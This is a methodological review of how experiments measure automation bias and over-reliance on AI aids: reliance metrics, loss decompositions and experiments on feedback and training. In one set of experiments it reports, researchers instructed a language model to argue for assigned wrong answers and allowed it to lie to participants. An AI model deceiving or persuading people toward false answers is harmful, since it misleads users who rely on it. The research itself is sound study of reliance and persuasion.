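Researchers cannot observe automation bias directly, so they infer it by comparing people's answers with the aid's advice. This inference can be wrong, because someone who relies sensibly on a good aid and someone who relies far too much on a poor one can follow wrong advice equally often. Whether an experiment can tell them apart depends on when participants see the advice, how the researchers chose the aid's mistakes and what they count.

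### Asking for an answer before the advice

In most recent experiments, participants give an answer, see the aid's advice and then give a final answer. Psychologists first used this design, known as the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI and found that 20 used this design.

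Recording people's answers before they see the aid's advice separates those whom the aid misled from those who would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the final answer alone does not show this difference. Someone who ends up with the aid's correct answer may have judged the advice well, or may have had the same answer all along.

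But asking for a first answer can change what people do next. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may stick to an answer once they have given it, and that many real decisions don't include this step. For example, a loan officer often sees the computer's score together with the application.

Whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own prediction may affect how well they rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and others in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made a prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation came closer to the ideal level of reliance than those who saw the case and the recommendation together, although the original analysis had found no clear difference in accuracy. Results from experiments in which people predict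 first may therefore not carry over to workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start.

Requiring a first answer also makes everyone look at the case. If automation bias consists of not looking, as Skitka and Mosier hold, this requirement removes much of what the researchers wanted to measure. They can still measure how readily people give up an answer they already have.

Finally, some people change their answer just because they see a question a second time. Only a control group that answers twice without advice can show how many of the changes are due to the aid.

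### Comparing answers with and without advice

Researchers can avoid the extra step by showing the advice in some cases and hiding it in others. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, did this with 175 adults, who had to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judge which of two photographs showed more people. The advice came from real image-recognition models, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of it was wrong.

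| Task | Model's recommendation | Correct without seeing it | Correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Right | 59.4% | 90.7% |
| Animals | Wrong | 58.0% | 21.9% |
| Crowds | Right | 72.3% | 90.4% |
| Crowds | Wrong | 71.4% | 35.4% |

Participants in the animal task settled on the model's wrong answer in 78% of cases. But people who never saw the wrong recommendation gave the same answer in 42% of cases, so the advice added 36 percentage points.

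The comparison resembles ordinary work more closely than the judge-advisor system does, but it gives only averages, so it can't show which answers the advice changed. If we assume that wrong advice never led anyone to the right answer, participants gave up about 62% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given about the animals (36.1 of 58.0 percentage points). If we assume that right advice never led anyone to a wrong answer, it prevented about 77% of the mistakes they would otherwise have made (31.3 of 40.6 points).

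These estimates suggest that people could sometimes tell good advice from bad, since they deferred to the model more often when it was right. They also noticed some warning signs. In the crowd task, they rejected 41% of wrong recommendations when the photograph was dark, blurred or otherwise flawed, and 30% when it looked normal.

### Choosing the aid's mistakes

Real AI aids may make too few mistakes to study in an experiment of reasonable length, so researchers often select cases the aid got wrong or invent wrong recommendations. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI entirely. Planting errors lets researchers know the correct answers and include as many wrong recommendations as they need, but it also changes how much participants should rely on the aid.

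In the study by Suresh and colleagues, the models were wrong on half of the selected questions. On a wider set of animal pictures, they were right between 72% and 89% of the time, and some participants watched a video that stated this figure. A person who would be right 58% of the time without help had good reason to follow such a model, even though they would appear to rely on it far too much if judged by the selected questions.

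The mix of questions also determines whether the advice appears to help. In the animal task, advice lowered accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points on average, because the losses from wrong advice slightly outweighed the gains from right advice. If the model had been right 80% of the time and people had reacted to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, accuracy would have risen by about 18 points. So although the experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misleads people, it gives little reason to think they would do better at work by following such a model less.

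### One set of cases and six measures

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A person and an aid each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 740, only the person on 60, only the aid on 160, and neither on 40. The person is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%. They disagree on the 220 questions where only one is right.

Someone who always follows the aid gets 900 cases right but also makes 60 negative consultations, in which they drop a correct answer for a wrong one. If nothing marks the bad advice, no other rule can be expected to do better, because the aid is right in 160 of the 220 disagreements and the person cannot tell in which 60 it is wrong.

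Now suppose that 50 of the 220 disagreements carry a visible warning, such as a blurred image, and that the person is right in 40 of those 50. In the 170 disagreements without a warning, the aid is right in 150. The best rule is to keep one's own answer when there is a warning and to follow the aid otherwise, which gives 740 + 40 + 150 = 930 correct answers.

Researchers could describe this person's behaviour with any of the following measures.

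| Measure | What researchers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice | All cases |
| Switching rate | Answers changed after the advice | All cases or, as here, disagreements |
| Negative consultations | Correct answers changed to wrong ones | All cases |
| Wrong advice followed | Final answers that match wrong advice | Cases with wrong advice |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong answers changed to the aid's right one | Cases in which only the aid was right |
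| Relative self-reliance | Correct answers kept against wrong advice | Cases in which only the person was right |

The next table applies them to four ways of using the aid. In every row, the person keeps an answer that the aid confirms. In the last row, the person follows the aid in 170 disagreements picked at random, the same number as under the best rule.

| The person follows the aid | Agreement | Switching | Negative consultations | Wrong advice followed | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct answers |
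|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 78% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 800 |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 6% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 900 |
| Unless there is a warning | 95% | 77% | 2% | 60% | 94% | 67% | 930 |
| In a random 170 disagreements | 95% | 77% | 4.6% | 86% | 77% | 23% | About 877 |

The best rule and the random one have the same agreement and switching rates, but the random one produces 53 fewer correct answers. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for yes-or-no decisions. If an aid is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its recommendations, their final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they accept.

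They also work out what to expect from people who cannot tell good advice from bad. If such people accept a share *A* of the recommendations, and the aid is right with probability *a*, then

expected accuracy = *Aa* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *a*).

With both at 70%, this comes to 58%. For any aid that is more accurate than chance, the result rises with *A* and reaches the aid's accuracy only when people accept all of its advice. People can therefore expect to be more accurate than the aid only if they are better than chance at spotting its mistakes.

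The share of wrong advice followed is misleading in a different way. Even the person who always ignores the aid "follows" 40% of its wrong advice, because the two make the same mistake in 40 cases. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies counted a final answer as over-reliance whenever it matched wrong advice.

Negative consultations leave out these shared mistakes, but their rate alone does not show over-reliance, as in Friedman's study of doctors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats a rate of about 7% among pathology experts as the frequency of automation bias. In the example, a person using the best possible rule would have a rate of 6% if nothing distinguished bad advice from good.

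Researchers use different labels as well as different measures. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the aid's right one, the three schools that Raees and Papangelis describe may call it "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance". As a result, two studies that both report "over-reliance" may have counted different things.

### Reading the two-part measure

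Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together make up the measure that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. They ignore all cases in which the aid confirms the person's first answer, since nobody can tell from those whom the person relied on. The two numbers are

relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the aid's right one / cases in which only the aid was right,

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept against wrong advice / cases in which only the person was right.

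A score of 100% on both would mean the person always recognised whether they or the aid was right. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach that score, because some of an aid's errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

In a test of the measure, 200 online participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, saw an AI's verdict after each judgement and could then change their answer. Half of the participants also saw the words that had influenced the AI most.

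| Condition | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

In the first row, participants switched answers at almost the same rate whether or not they should have. They gave up a correct answer in 28.1% of the cases where the AI was wrong (a self-reliance of 71.9%) and a wrong answer in 29.6% of the cases where it was right. People switching at random would also show similar rates, which suggests that participants could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that they could.

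Adding the two numbers shows this quickly. Someone who switches in a random share of disagreements will get a total of about 100%, as in the last row of the example. The total was 101.5% for participants who saw only the verdict and 108.3% for those who also saw the highlighted words. The highlighting may have helped a little, but the evidence for its effect on relative AI reliance was borderline, and self-reliance did not change significantly.

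Schemmer and colleagues also call reliance appropriate only if the person with the aid does better than either would alone. This standard is a useful goal for designers but a harsh way to judge a user. In the example without warnings, a user who always follows the aid gets 900 answers correct, the same number as the aid alone. That user would fail the standard even though no better result was possible.

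### Estimates and written text

For numerical estimates, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Logg and colleagues did this in their photograph experiment. According to the research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move about 30% of the way, while general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an AI's help moved about 54%.

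Neither figure is too high or too low in itself. If the errors of both estimates are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate average gives the advice a weight of

best weight = *p*² / (*p*² + *a*²),

where *p* is the person's typical error and *a* the aid's. Two equally good estimates deserve equal weight. If the aid's typical error is half the person's, its advice deserves a weight of 0.8, and a doctor who gives it 0.54 relies on it too little.

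The measure also has practical problems. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It can fall below 0 when people move away from the advice or rise above 1 when they overshoot it, and researchers often trim such values, which can hide strong reactions. Rosbach and colleagues describe an alternative that always lies between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of the change. If a person's first estimate is 40 and the advice is 60, moving away to 20 gives a score of 0.33, the same as moving a third of the way towards the advice.

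These measures work even less well for written text. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that earlier studies mostly used systems that predict a label, so researchers could measure reliance by whether people accepted or rejected the label. A user of a language model can keep one sentence, rewrite another and put an idea from the text into their own words.

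*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 34 people who wrote answers to questions about company policy with a model's help. Participants often added the model's text to their own correct answer, even when the two contradicted each other. These answers would show heavy reliance if measured by the number of copied words, but none if measured by whether they contained the correct answer.

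### How much people rely and in which cases

The usual definition of over-reliance, accepting wrong advice, can also lead to a contradiction. In the example without warnings, suppose a person follows the aid in 170 of the disagreements, chosen at random. They get 877 right, while the aid alone gets 900, so following it more often would help. Yet they have accepted 86% of its wrong advice, which is severe over-reliance by the usual definition.

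Guo and colleagues built their framework to remove this contradiction. They write the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which a person ends up with the aid's answer, as

reliance level = P(final answer = advice | advice ≠ own first answer).

The appropriate level is what a perfectly rational person would reach if they knew how often each side is right, given everything visible in the case. In the example, it is 100% without warnings and 77% (170 out of 220) with them.

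Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a different standard, by which people over-rely when they accept a larger share of recommendations than the aid gets right. By this standard, the person who reaches 930 over-relies because they accepted 95% of the recommendations from an aid that is right 90% of the time, even though accepting fewer would lower their score.

Guo and colleagues then measure what people lose. Their baseline is the score of the better of two simple policies, always or never following the aid, which is 900 in the example. Their benchmark is the score of the rational person who uses all the visible information, which is 930 with the warnings. The difference of 30 is the most anyone could expect to gain by combining the two sources.

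People can fall short of the benchmark by relying on the aid too much or too little, or by relying on it in the wrong cases. To separate these losses, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score a person could reach at their actual level of reliance. The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and this score, and the discrimination loss is the gap between this score and the person's actual score.

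| The person follows the aid | Reliance level | Correct answers | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every disagreement | 100% | 900 | 900 | 30 | 0 |
| In a random 170 disagreements | 77% | 877 | 930 | 0 | 53 |
| In a random 190 disagreements | 86% | 886 | 918 | 12 | 32 |

The person in the first row over-relies and loses 30 correct answers by ignoring the warnings. The second person has exactly the appropriate reliance level and does worse. The third also over-relies, but most of the loss comes from following the aid in the wrong disagreements. (The published framework divides each loss by the possible gain, here 30, so that researchers can compare different tasks.)

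Measuring losses also shows whether a wrong reliance level matters. If the person and the aid are equally accurate and nothing distinguishes one case from another, every reliance level from 0% to 100% gives the same expected score, so even a large departure from a supposedly ideal level does no harm.

### What the Bansal experiment shows

The third row of the table resembles a real result. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked online participants to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. (A separate task, judging the sentiment of texts, led to the same conclusions.) The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so neither was clearly the better one to trust. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation. Others also saw explanations for its most likely answer, for its two most likely answers,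 or for one or two depending on the case.

People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no detectable further improvement. The explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely too much on the AI.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the law school questions and confirmed that people over-relied on the AI in every condition, but the reliance loss was very small. Most of the shortfall came from accepting the AI's advice in the wrong cases, so people could have gained much more by learning where it tended to fail than by following it a little less often.

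The measured discrimination loss depends on how researchers calculate the benchmark. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the collected answers as a full description of the task. When nearly every case is different, this amounts to choosing between the person and the AI with hindsight. In the 1,000-case example without warnings, someone who follows the aid in a random 170 disagreements gets about 877 cases right. Nobody without hindsight could expect to do better at that reliance level, so there is no discrimination loss. With hindsight, a person could follow the aid in the 160 disagreements where it is right and in only 10 where it is wrong, and get 950 right. Against this hindsight benchmark, the person who picked at random has a discrimination loss of about 73 cases.

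Guo and colleagues present this benchmark as an upper limit. They also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. But their rational person knows from the start how often each side is right in each kind of case, which participants would have had to learn. Part of the measured loss may have occurred because participants lacked this information, not because they used it carelessly.

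The framework also applies only when people have their own answer, consult the advice and then choose one of the two, so it excludes cases where they settle on a number in between or edit suggested text. Nor can it distinguish discrimination loss caused by misjudging the aid from loss caused by misjudging oneself.

### What researchers need to establish

Before researchers call a pattern automation bias, they need to know what people would have answered without the aid. Otherwise they will blame the bias for mistakes that people would have made anyway. They can ask each participant for an answer before showing the advice, or use a control group that gets no advice, although a control group shows only how people answer on average.

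Researchers also need to know whether the person or the aid is right more often when they disagree. For yes-or-no questions where nothing marks bad advice, comparing overall accuracy is enough, because whichever is right more often overall is also right more often when they disagree. If some cases carry a warning, researchers have to compare accuracy separately for cases with and without it.

The experiment must also make it possible for people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed another study of fake hotel reviews, by Lai and Tan, in which the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that their own judgements added almost nothing, so following it nearly every time was close to the best policy. Such a study can easily detect under-reliance, but even participants who always followed the AI would hardly be over-relying on it.

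Researchers should fault participants for missing a warning only if the participants could have seen and understood it. In the example, a blurred image is a reason to prefer one's own answer only because the person is right in 40 of the 50 blurred cases. Researchers can calculate this from their records, but participants can know it only if someone tells them, they have relevant experience, or they see enough outcomes to find out. If checking for the warning takes time, the rule for when a check is worthwhile also applies.

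Whether reliance shows a bias depends on how accurate participants expect the aid to be, as well as on its actual accuracy. If researchers describe an aid as highly accurate and then show participants a selection of cases in which half of its advice is wrong, participants may rely on it heavily only because they believed the description. In a fair test, researchers tell participants the true error rate or let them discover it.

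The errors should also lean towards the aid. The person who follows the aid in a random 170 disagreements accepts wrong advice in 46 cases where their own answer was right, and rejects right advice in 36 cases where their own answer was wrong. This person is bad at telling good advice from bad but relies on the aid the appropriate amount. Calling the 46 errors automation bias would suggest that the person should rely on the aid less. If they did so by keeping their own answer in 20 more disagreements, again at random, they would get about nine fewer answers right.

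A group's average reliance can be ideal even when every participant relies on the aid too much or too little. If half the participants followed the aid in every disagreement and the other half in only 55% of them, the average would be about 77%, the ideal level in the example with warnings, and researchers who looked only at the average would find no bias. They could calculate a rate for each participant instead, but a participant who answers 16 questions may disagree with the aid on only seven or eight, too few for a reliable rate.

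The person who always follows the aid despite clear and familiar warnings meets all these conditions. Their reliance level is 100% when 77% would be best, and as a result they get 30 fewer answers right.

### Errors that leave no disagreement

These methods work best for commission errors, where the aid gives an answer that researchers can compare with the person's. In an omission error, the aid gives no alert about a problem and the person does nothing. Researchers could treat the silence as advice that all is well, but they would still need to know whether the person would have noticed the problem without the aid.

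Asking people for a first answer doesn't solve this, because it makes them check an instrument they might otherwise have ignored. The best available evidence is a comparison with people who have no aid, as in Skitka's simulator experiment. This shows how many more events people missed on average with the aid, but not which people would have caught them without it.

Deciding how many omissions amount to over-reliance is even harder, because researchers need a standard for how people should divide their attention, like the one Bagheri and Jamieson tried to provide.

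Rare failures also make omission errors hard to measure. If an aid misses one event in 1,000, researchers would have to watch about 20,000 events to see 20 opportunities for an omission error. They can plant more failures, but people who learn that the aid fails more often should monitor it more closely than they would the real one.

### Workplaces without ground truth

Outside the laboratory, an organisation often knows only the rate at which its staff accept the aid's advice. Suppose clerks at a benefits office accept 95% of recommendations. The office cannot tell from this figure whether they use the best rule in the example or follow the aid in disagreements picked at random, because both would produce the same rate. Even if the office knew that the aid was right 90% of the time, final accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95% under the formulas of Schoeffer and colleagues.

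The records also seldom contain the clerks' own first opinions, so a clerk who independently reached the same conclusion as the AI looks the same as one who clicked "accept" without reading the file. A very short time on the page might suggest that the clerk didn't read the file, but simple cases take little time too.

The office could learn more by hiding the recommendation in a random selection of cases. If clerks approved 60% of claims without it and 70% with it, the recommendation would be changing their decisions, but the office still would not know whether the additional approvals were right.

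To find that out, the office needs ground truth that does not depend on the aid or the clerks. It could ask experienced reviewers to decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the clerk's decision. If the reviewers saw the recommendation, they might defer to it too, and their agreement would make the aid look more accurate than it is.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matters because the effects are often small. A panel that is wrong in 5% of cases can't reliably confirm that clerks abandoned correct answers in 6% of them.

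## Whether feedback on outcomes corrects over-reliance

An organisation that collects correct answers can show them to the people who use the aid. If people keep relying on a bad aid because they never learn that it was wrong, seeing those answers should make them rely on it less. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments in which people got advice in conversation, mostly from a language model.

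### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Half of the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). Students in a pilot study got only 47% of the answers right, slightly worse than guessing.

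Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer afterwards. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for in each discussion and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but did not tell them it was a language model.

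The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record: depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the last conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The reliance level for that last question is the share of participants who switched answers.

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, 128 other students had the same conversations without learning the answers.

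| Adviser's record before the last question | Switched to its answer, with feedback | Switched to its answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, people followed the never-right adviser much less than the always-right one. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference.

All these figures are high partly because participants felt unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of just over 20. Jones and colleagues assumed that someone with no confidence at all would switch half the time by chance, and that someone who was certain would never switch:

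chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2,

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This came to 40% on average, so even the never-right adviser had some real influence.

These participants had little to lose by following an adviser that had just been wrong four times, because their own answers to the last question were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In the earlier illustration, a user who initially expected 90% accuracy still expected 64% after seeing four errors, and following an adviser with a 64% chance of being right is better than guessing. The 61% is therefore weak evidence that people ignored the feedback.

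### Giving up a correct answer

Switching was much harder to justify in Experiment 3, because the last question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Everyone who switched therefore replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. By the formula above, only about 3% should have done so by chance.

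Jones and colleagues also randomly assigned the 420 students to get feedback or no feedback, which they had not done before. About half of the students had conversations, and the others saw a one-line hint from an AI assistant that gave an answer without reasons.

| Form of advice | Record before the last question | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
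| Conversation | Never right | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Never right | 6% | 16% |

Again, the adviser's record mattered only to people who got feedback. Without it, nearly half of those who talked to the never-right adviser gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of. The never-right adviser seems to have been more persuasive than the always-right one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

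Averaged over the two kinds of adviser, people who had conversations gave up correct answers about as often with feedback (44%) as without it (43%). Feedback made people less likely to follow the adviser with the bad record but more likely to follow the one with the good record, which was also wrong on the last question. With the good-record adviser, 67% switched with feedback and 38% without. Jones and colleagues don't test this difference separately, but each group had at least 39 people, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

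Most ordinary decision aids are right most of the time, so users who see the outcomes will mostly see the aid succeed. They will probably come to follow it more, including when it is wrong. Their overall results may well improve, but an employer who introduces feedback to reduce commission errors could increase them instead.

People followed hints far less often than conversations (17% against 42% overall), but feedback also helped them tell good hints from bad ones. On the main measure, the effect of the adviser's record was not significantly smaller for hints than for conversations. Participants may have learned how often its answers were right, as they would with a weather forecast, without forming a bond with the adviser.

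### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited adults in the United States online. Some worked in pairs, with one participant advising the other, while others talked to GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Before the last question, advisers had been right either always or half the time. Participants felt sure about the last question, and the adviser was right on it for about half of them.

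Participants were much more likely to switch to the language model's answer on the last question if the model had always been right (90%) than if it had been right half the time (55%). For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Human advisers often could not explain why their assigned answer was right. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One supported a true claim by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant who hears a bad argument and then learns that the answer was correct may think the adviser was lucky. Participants noticed that the human advisers whose answers were always right had made few mistakes, but rated them only slightly more reliable than those whose answers were right half the time.

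In the first conversation, 83% of people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. This is poor evidence that people generally favour advice from machines, because the model's messages were about four times as long and contained far more calculations and appeals to scientific principles.

Whether participants thought their adviser was a person or a machine seems to have mattered little. Nobody told them which it was. Those with the model nearly always guessed correctly, but about half of those with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI. They were about as likely to switch whichever they believed (51% and 47%).

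### A high starting point

Most people deferred to the adviser in the first conversation, before it had any track record, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer once it had proved reliable. Between the first and fourth conversations of Experiment 1, the share of people who switched when they disagreed with the adviser fell from 56% to 35% for the never-right adviser and from 77% to 54% for the half-right adviser, but rose from 80% to 95% for the always-right adviser. In Experiment 2, without feedback, reliance showed no clear trend in any group.

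The researchers conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and then falls. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), an older study of human advisers, similarly found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

This asymmetry can arise without any special sensitivity to errors, because a user who starts near 100% has little room to go up. The user in the earlier illustration would rise from 90% to only 93% after four right answers but fall to 64% after four wrong ones.

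Experiment 3 fits this conclusion less well. Compared with the groups without feedback, people who saw the always-right adviser succeed followed it 29 points more, and people who saw the never-right adviser fail followed it 27 points less. When people were sure of their own answer, their reliance did have room to rise, and seeing successes raised it about as much as seeing failures lowered it.

Part of the rise may have come from participants losing confidence in their own judgement. The first four questions were always two that they had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly, so participants who received feedback learned that they had been wrong about things they felt sure of. Those with the always-right adviser also learned that it had been right both times. Jones and colleagues chose such questions partly because they expected these surprises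 to have a strong influence. The extra switching could therefore reflect more trust in the adviser, less trust in oneself or both, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### Rejecting a claim without doubting the adviser

People without feedback were still more likely to accept true claims than false ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, those who disagreed with their adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time if the adviser was always right and 53% of the time if it was never right. The gap was similar in the first conversation, when 88% accepted a true claim and 54% accepted a false one. The adviser had no track record yet, so people must have been reacting to the claims themselves.

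This ability to resist false claims depended on how sure people were. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that at a confidence of 50, language models were about equally persuasive whether they argued for a true or a false answer. At a confidence of 90, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. One-line hints showed no such advantage, so people seem to have needed the arguments to find something wrong with them. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade on it.

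Yet participants who had rejected false claims from the adviser that was always wrong followed it on the last question as readily as anyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They call this especially concerning because noticing a system's mistakes might not be enough to make people sceptical of it.

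But the participants had very little evidence. The adviser disagreed with them in only two of the first four conversations. In Experiment 2, they rejected the never-right adviser's claim in 47% of these disagreements, or about once per person, and the always-right adviser's claim about once for every three people. If the user in the earlier illustration rejected claims at these rates, and counted each rejected claim as an error and every other claim as correct, they would expect about 86% accuracy from the never-right adviser and 90% from the always-right one. The effect of such a small difference would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size, so these participants may have learned from their doubts after all.

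### What people said about the adviser

Participants rated the adviser after the last conversation. In Experiment 2, they reported that the never-right adviser had said incorrect things more often than the always-right one (averages of 4.0 and 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they had followed both equally. In Experiment 1, participants who received feedback rated their likelihood of following the never-right adviser in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them had just followed its advice.

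Participants' ratings seem to have reflected something about the adviser's quality that their decisions did not. But this is hard to interpret because they gave the ratings only after making all their decisions, and being asked about the adviser's mistakes may have prompted them to think of some. The pattern was also less consistent in Experiment 3, where people without feedback rated the adviser that was never right as less persuasive and more likely to be deceiving them, but their estimates of how often it was wrong did not follow its record.

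Even with feedback, participants could not tell why the adviser was wrong. Those in Experiment 1 thought the adviser that was never right was about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers (5.9). Someone who mistakes deliberate misdirection for honest error may keep using the adviser on other subjects.

### Learning about an adviser without feedback

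Other experiments have found that people can learn how good an adviser is without being told the correct answers. In the study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, as Jones and colleagues describe it, participants estimated the years of historical events such as the signing of the US constitution. The advisers gave a year and a range that should contain the true year. A very wide range suggested that the adviser didn't know. A guess of 1450 for the constitution was obviously poor, but a guess of 1778 might remind participants of something they half knew and so improve their opinion of the adviser.

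Advice on a question with two possible answers contains much less of this information. A wrong answer looks no more extreme than a right one, and a language model can give plausible reasons for it.

The experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) was closer in design to Jones's experiments, because its questions also had two possible answers. Pescetelli and Yeung flashed two boxes of dots on a screen and asked 46 people which box contained more. After each judgement, one of four virtual advisers gave an opinion, and the participant could revise the answer. Two of the advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

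The more accurate advisers had more influence on participants' answers, and this effect did not differ reliably between participants with and without feedback. The 23 participants without feedback also tended to rate the more accurate advisers higher, but not by enough to rule out chance. With groups this small, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from feedback.

Pescetelli and Yeung use the term "agreement in confidence" for their explanation of how people learn which advisers to trust. A person who feels certain has good reason to trust an adviser less when the adviser disagrees, but disagreement means little when the person is only guessing. Over many cases, someone who keeps track in this way will come to favour the more accurate advisers, provided that the advisers don't make the same mistakes as that person.

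Their second experiment removed that condition by again using four advisers but varying how often they agreed with the participant separately from how often they were right. Without feedback, people rated the advisers who agreed with them more highly. Accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings, though it slightly affected whose advice people followed. Even participants who got feedback gave advisers some extra credit for agreeing with them, although the feedback showed that agreement did not make an adviser more accurate. Without feedback, then, people mostly learn who agrees with them, as Lu and Yin also found.

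Participants had no such cue in the conversations with language models. Every adviser agreed with two of the participant's confident answers and disagreed with two others. The always-right adviser agreed with the two correct answers and the never-right adviser with the two wrong ones, but the two advisers looked the same to someone who felt sure of all four.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these questions. Of the answers that participants gave with a confidence of at least 90, 45% were wrong, so those answers were an unreliable standard for judging the adviser.

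The number of cases also matters. In the dots experiment, participants saw each adviser about 100 times and could compare it with three others. They were right about 71% of the time on their own, so by the agreement formula they would have agreed with the more accurate advisers in about 63% of cases and with the less accurate ones in about 54%. Four conversations with a single adviser are too few to notice that difference.

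The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People can learn something about an adviser without feedback when their own confident answers are usually right and they get advice from it many times. A translator who uses a language model every day in her own languages is in roughly that position. But people often consult language models about things they don't know, so they have few reliable answers of their own to compare with the model's.

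### Meeting the aid's failures in training

Trainers can give feedback only at the start, by letting people see the aid fail and hoping they remember it. A laboratory in Berlin tested this in several experiments in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm and gave a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening the system's readings before they ordered a repair.

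Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, warned all participants that the aid could fail. Half of them also experienced failures during training, when the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among participants who had only been warned, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The latter group had also checked the readings more often while everything seemed normal.

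The aid soon missed another fault. This time only 22% of those without the special training missed it too, about the same as those who had the training, so they seem to have learned as much from one failure on the job as the others had from the training.

At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, and 74% of the participants followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups. They had learned that the aid could stay silent when something was wrong, but they had not learned to doubt its diagnoses. The analysis included only 23 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast between the two kinds of error is striking.

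In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, Bahner and colleagues found the reverse when the training included false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Participants who had seen false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. The training thus reduced complacency only towards the function that had failed. It is harder to say how much the training reduced commission errors, because only 21% of the participants, about five people, followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

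A larger experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives a better estimate. 88 students used the same simulation, and the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, only two of the 44 students who had received the early one followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20%). Whether the aid had been right five or twenty times in between made no significant difference.

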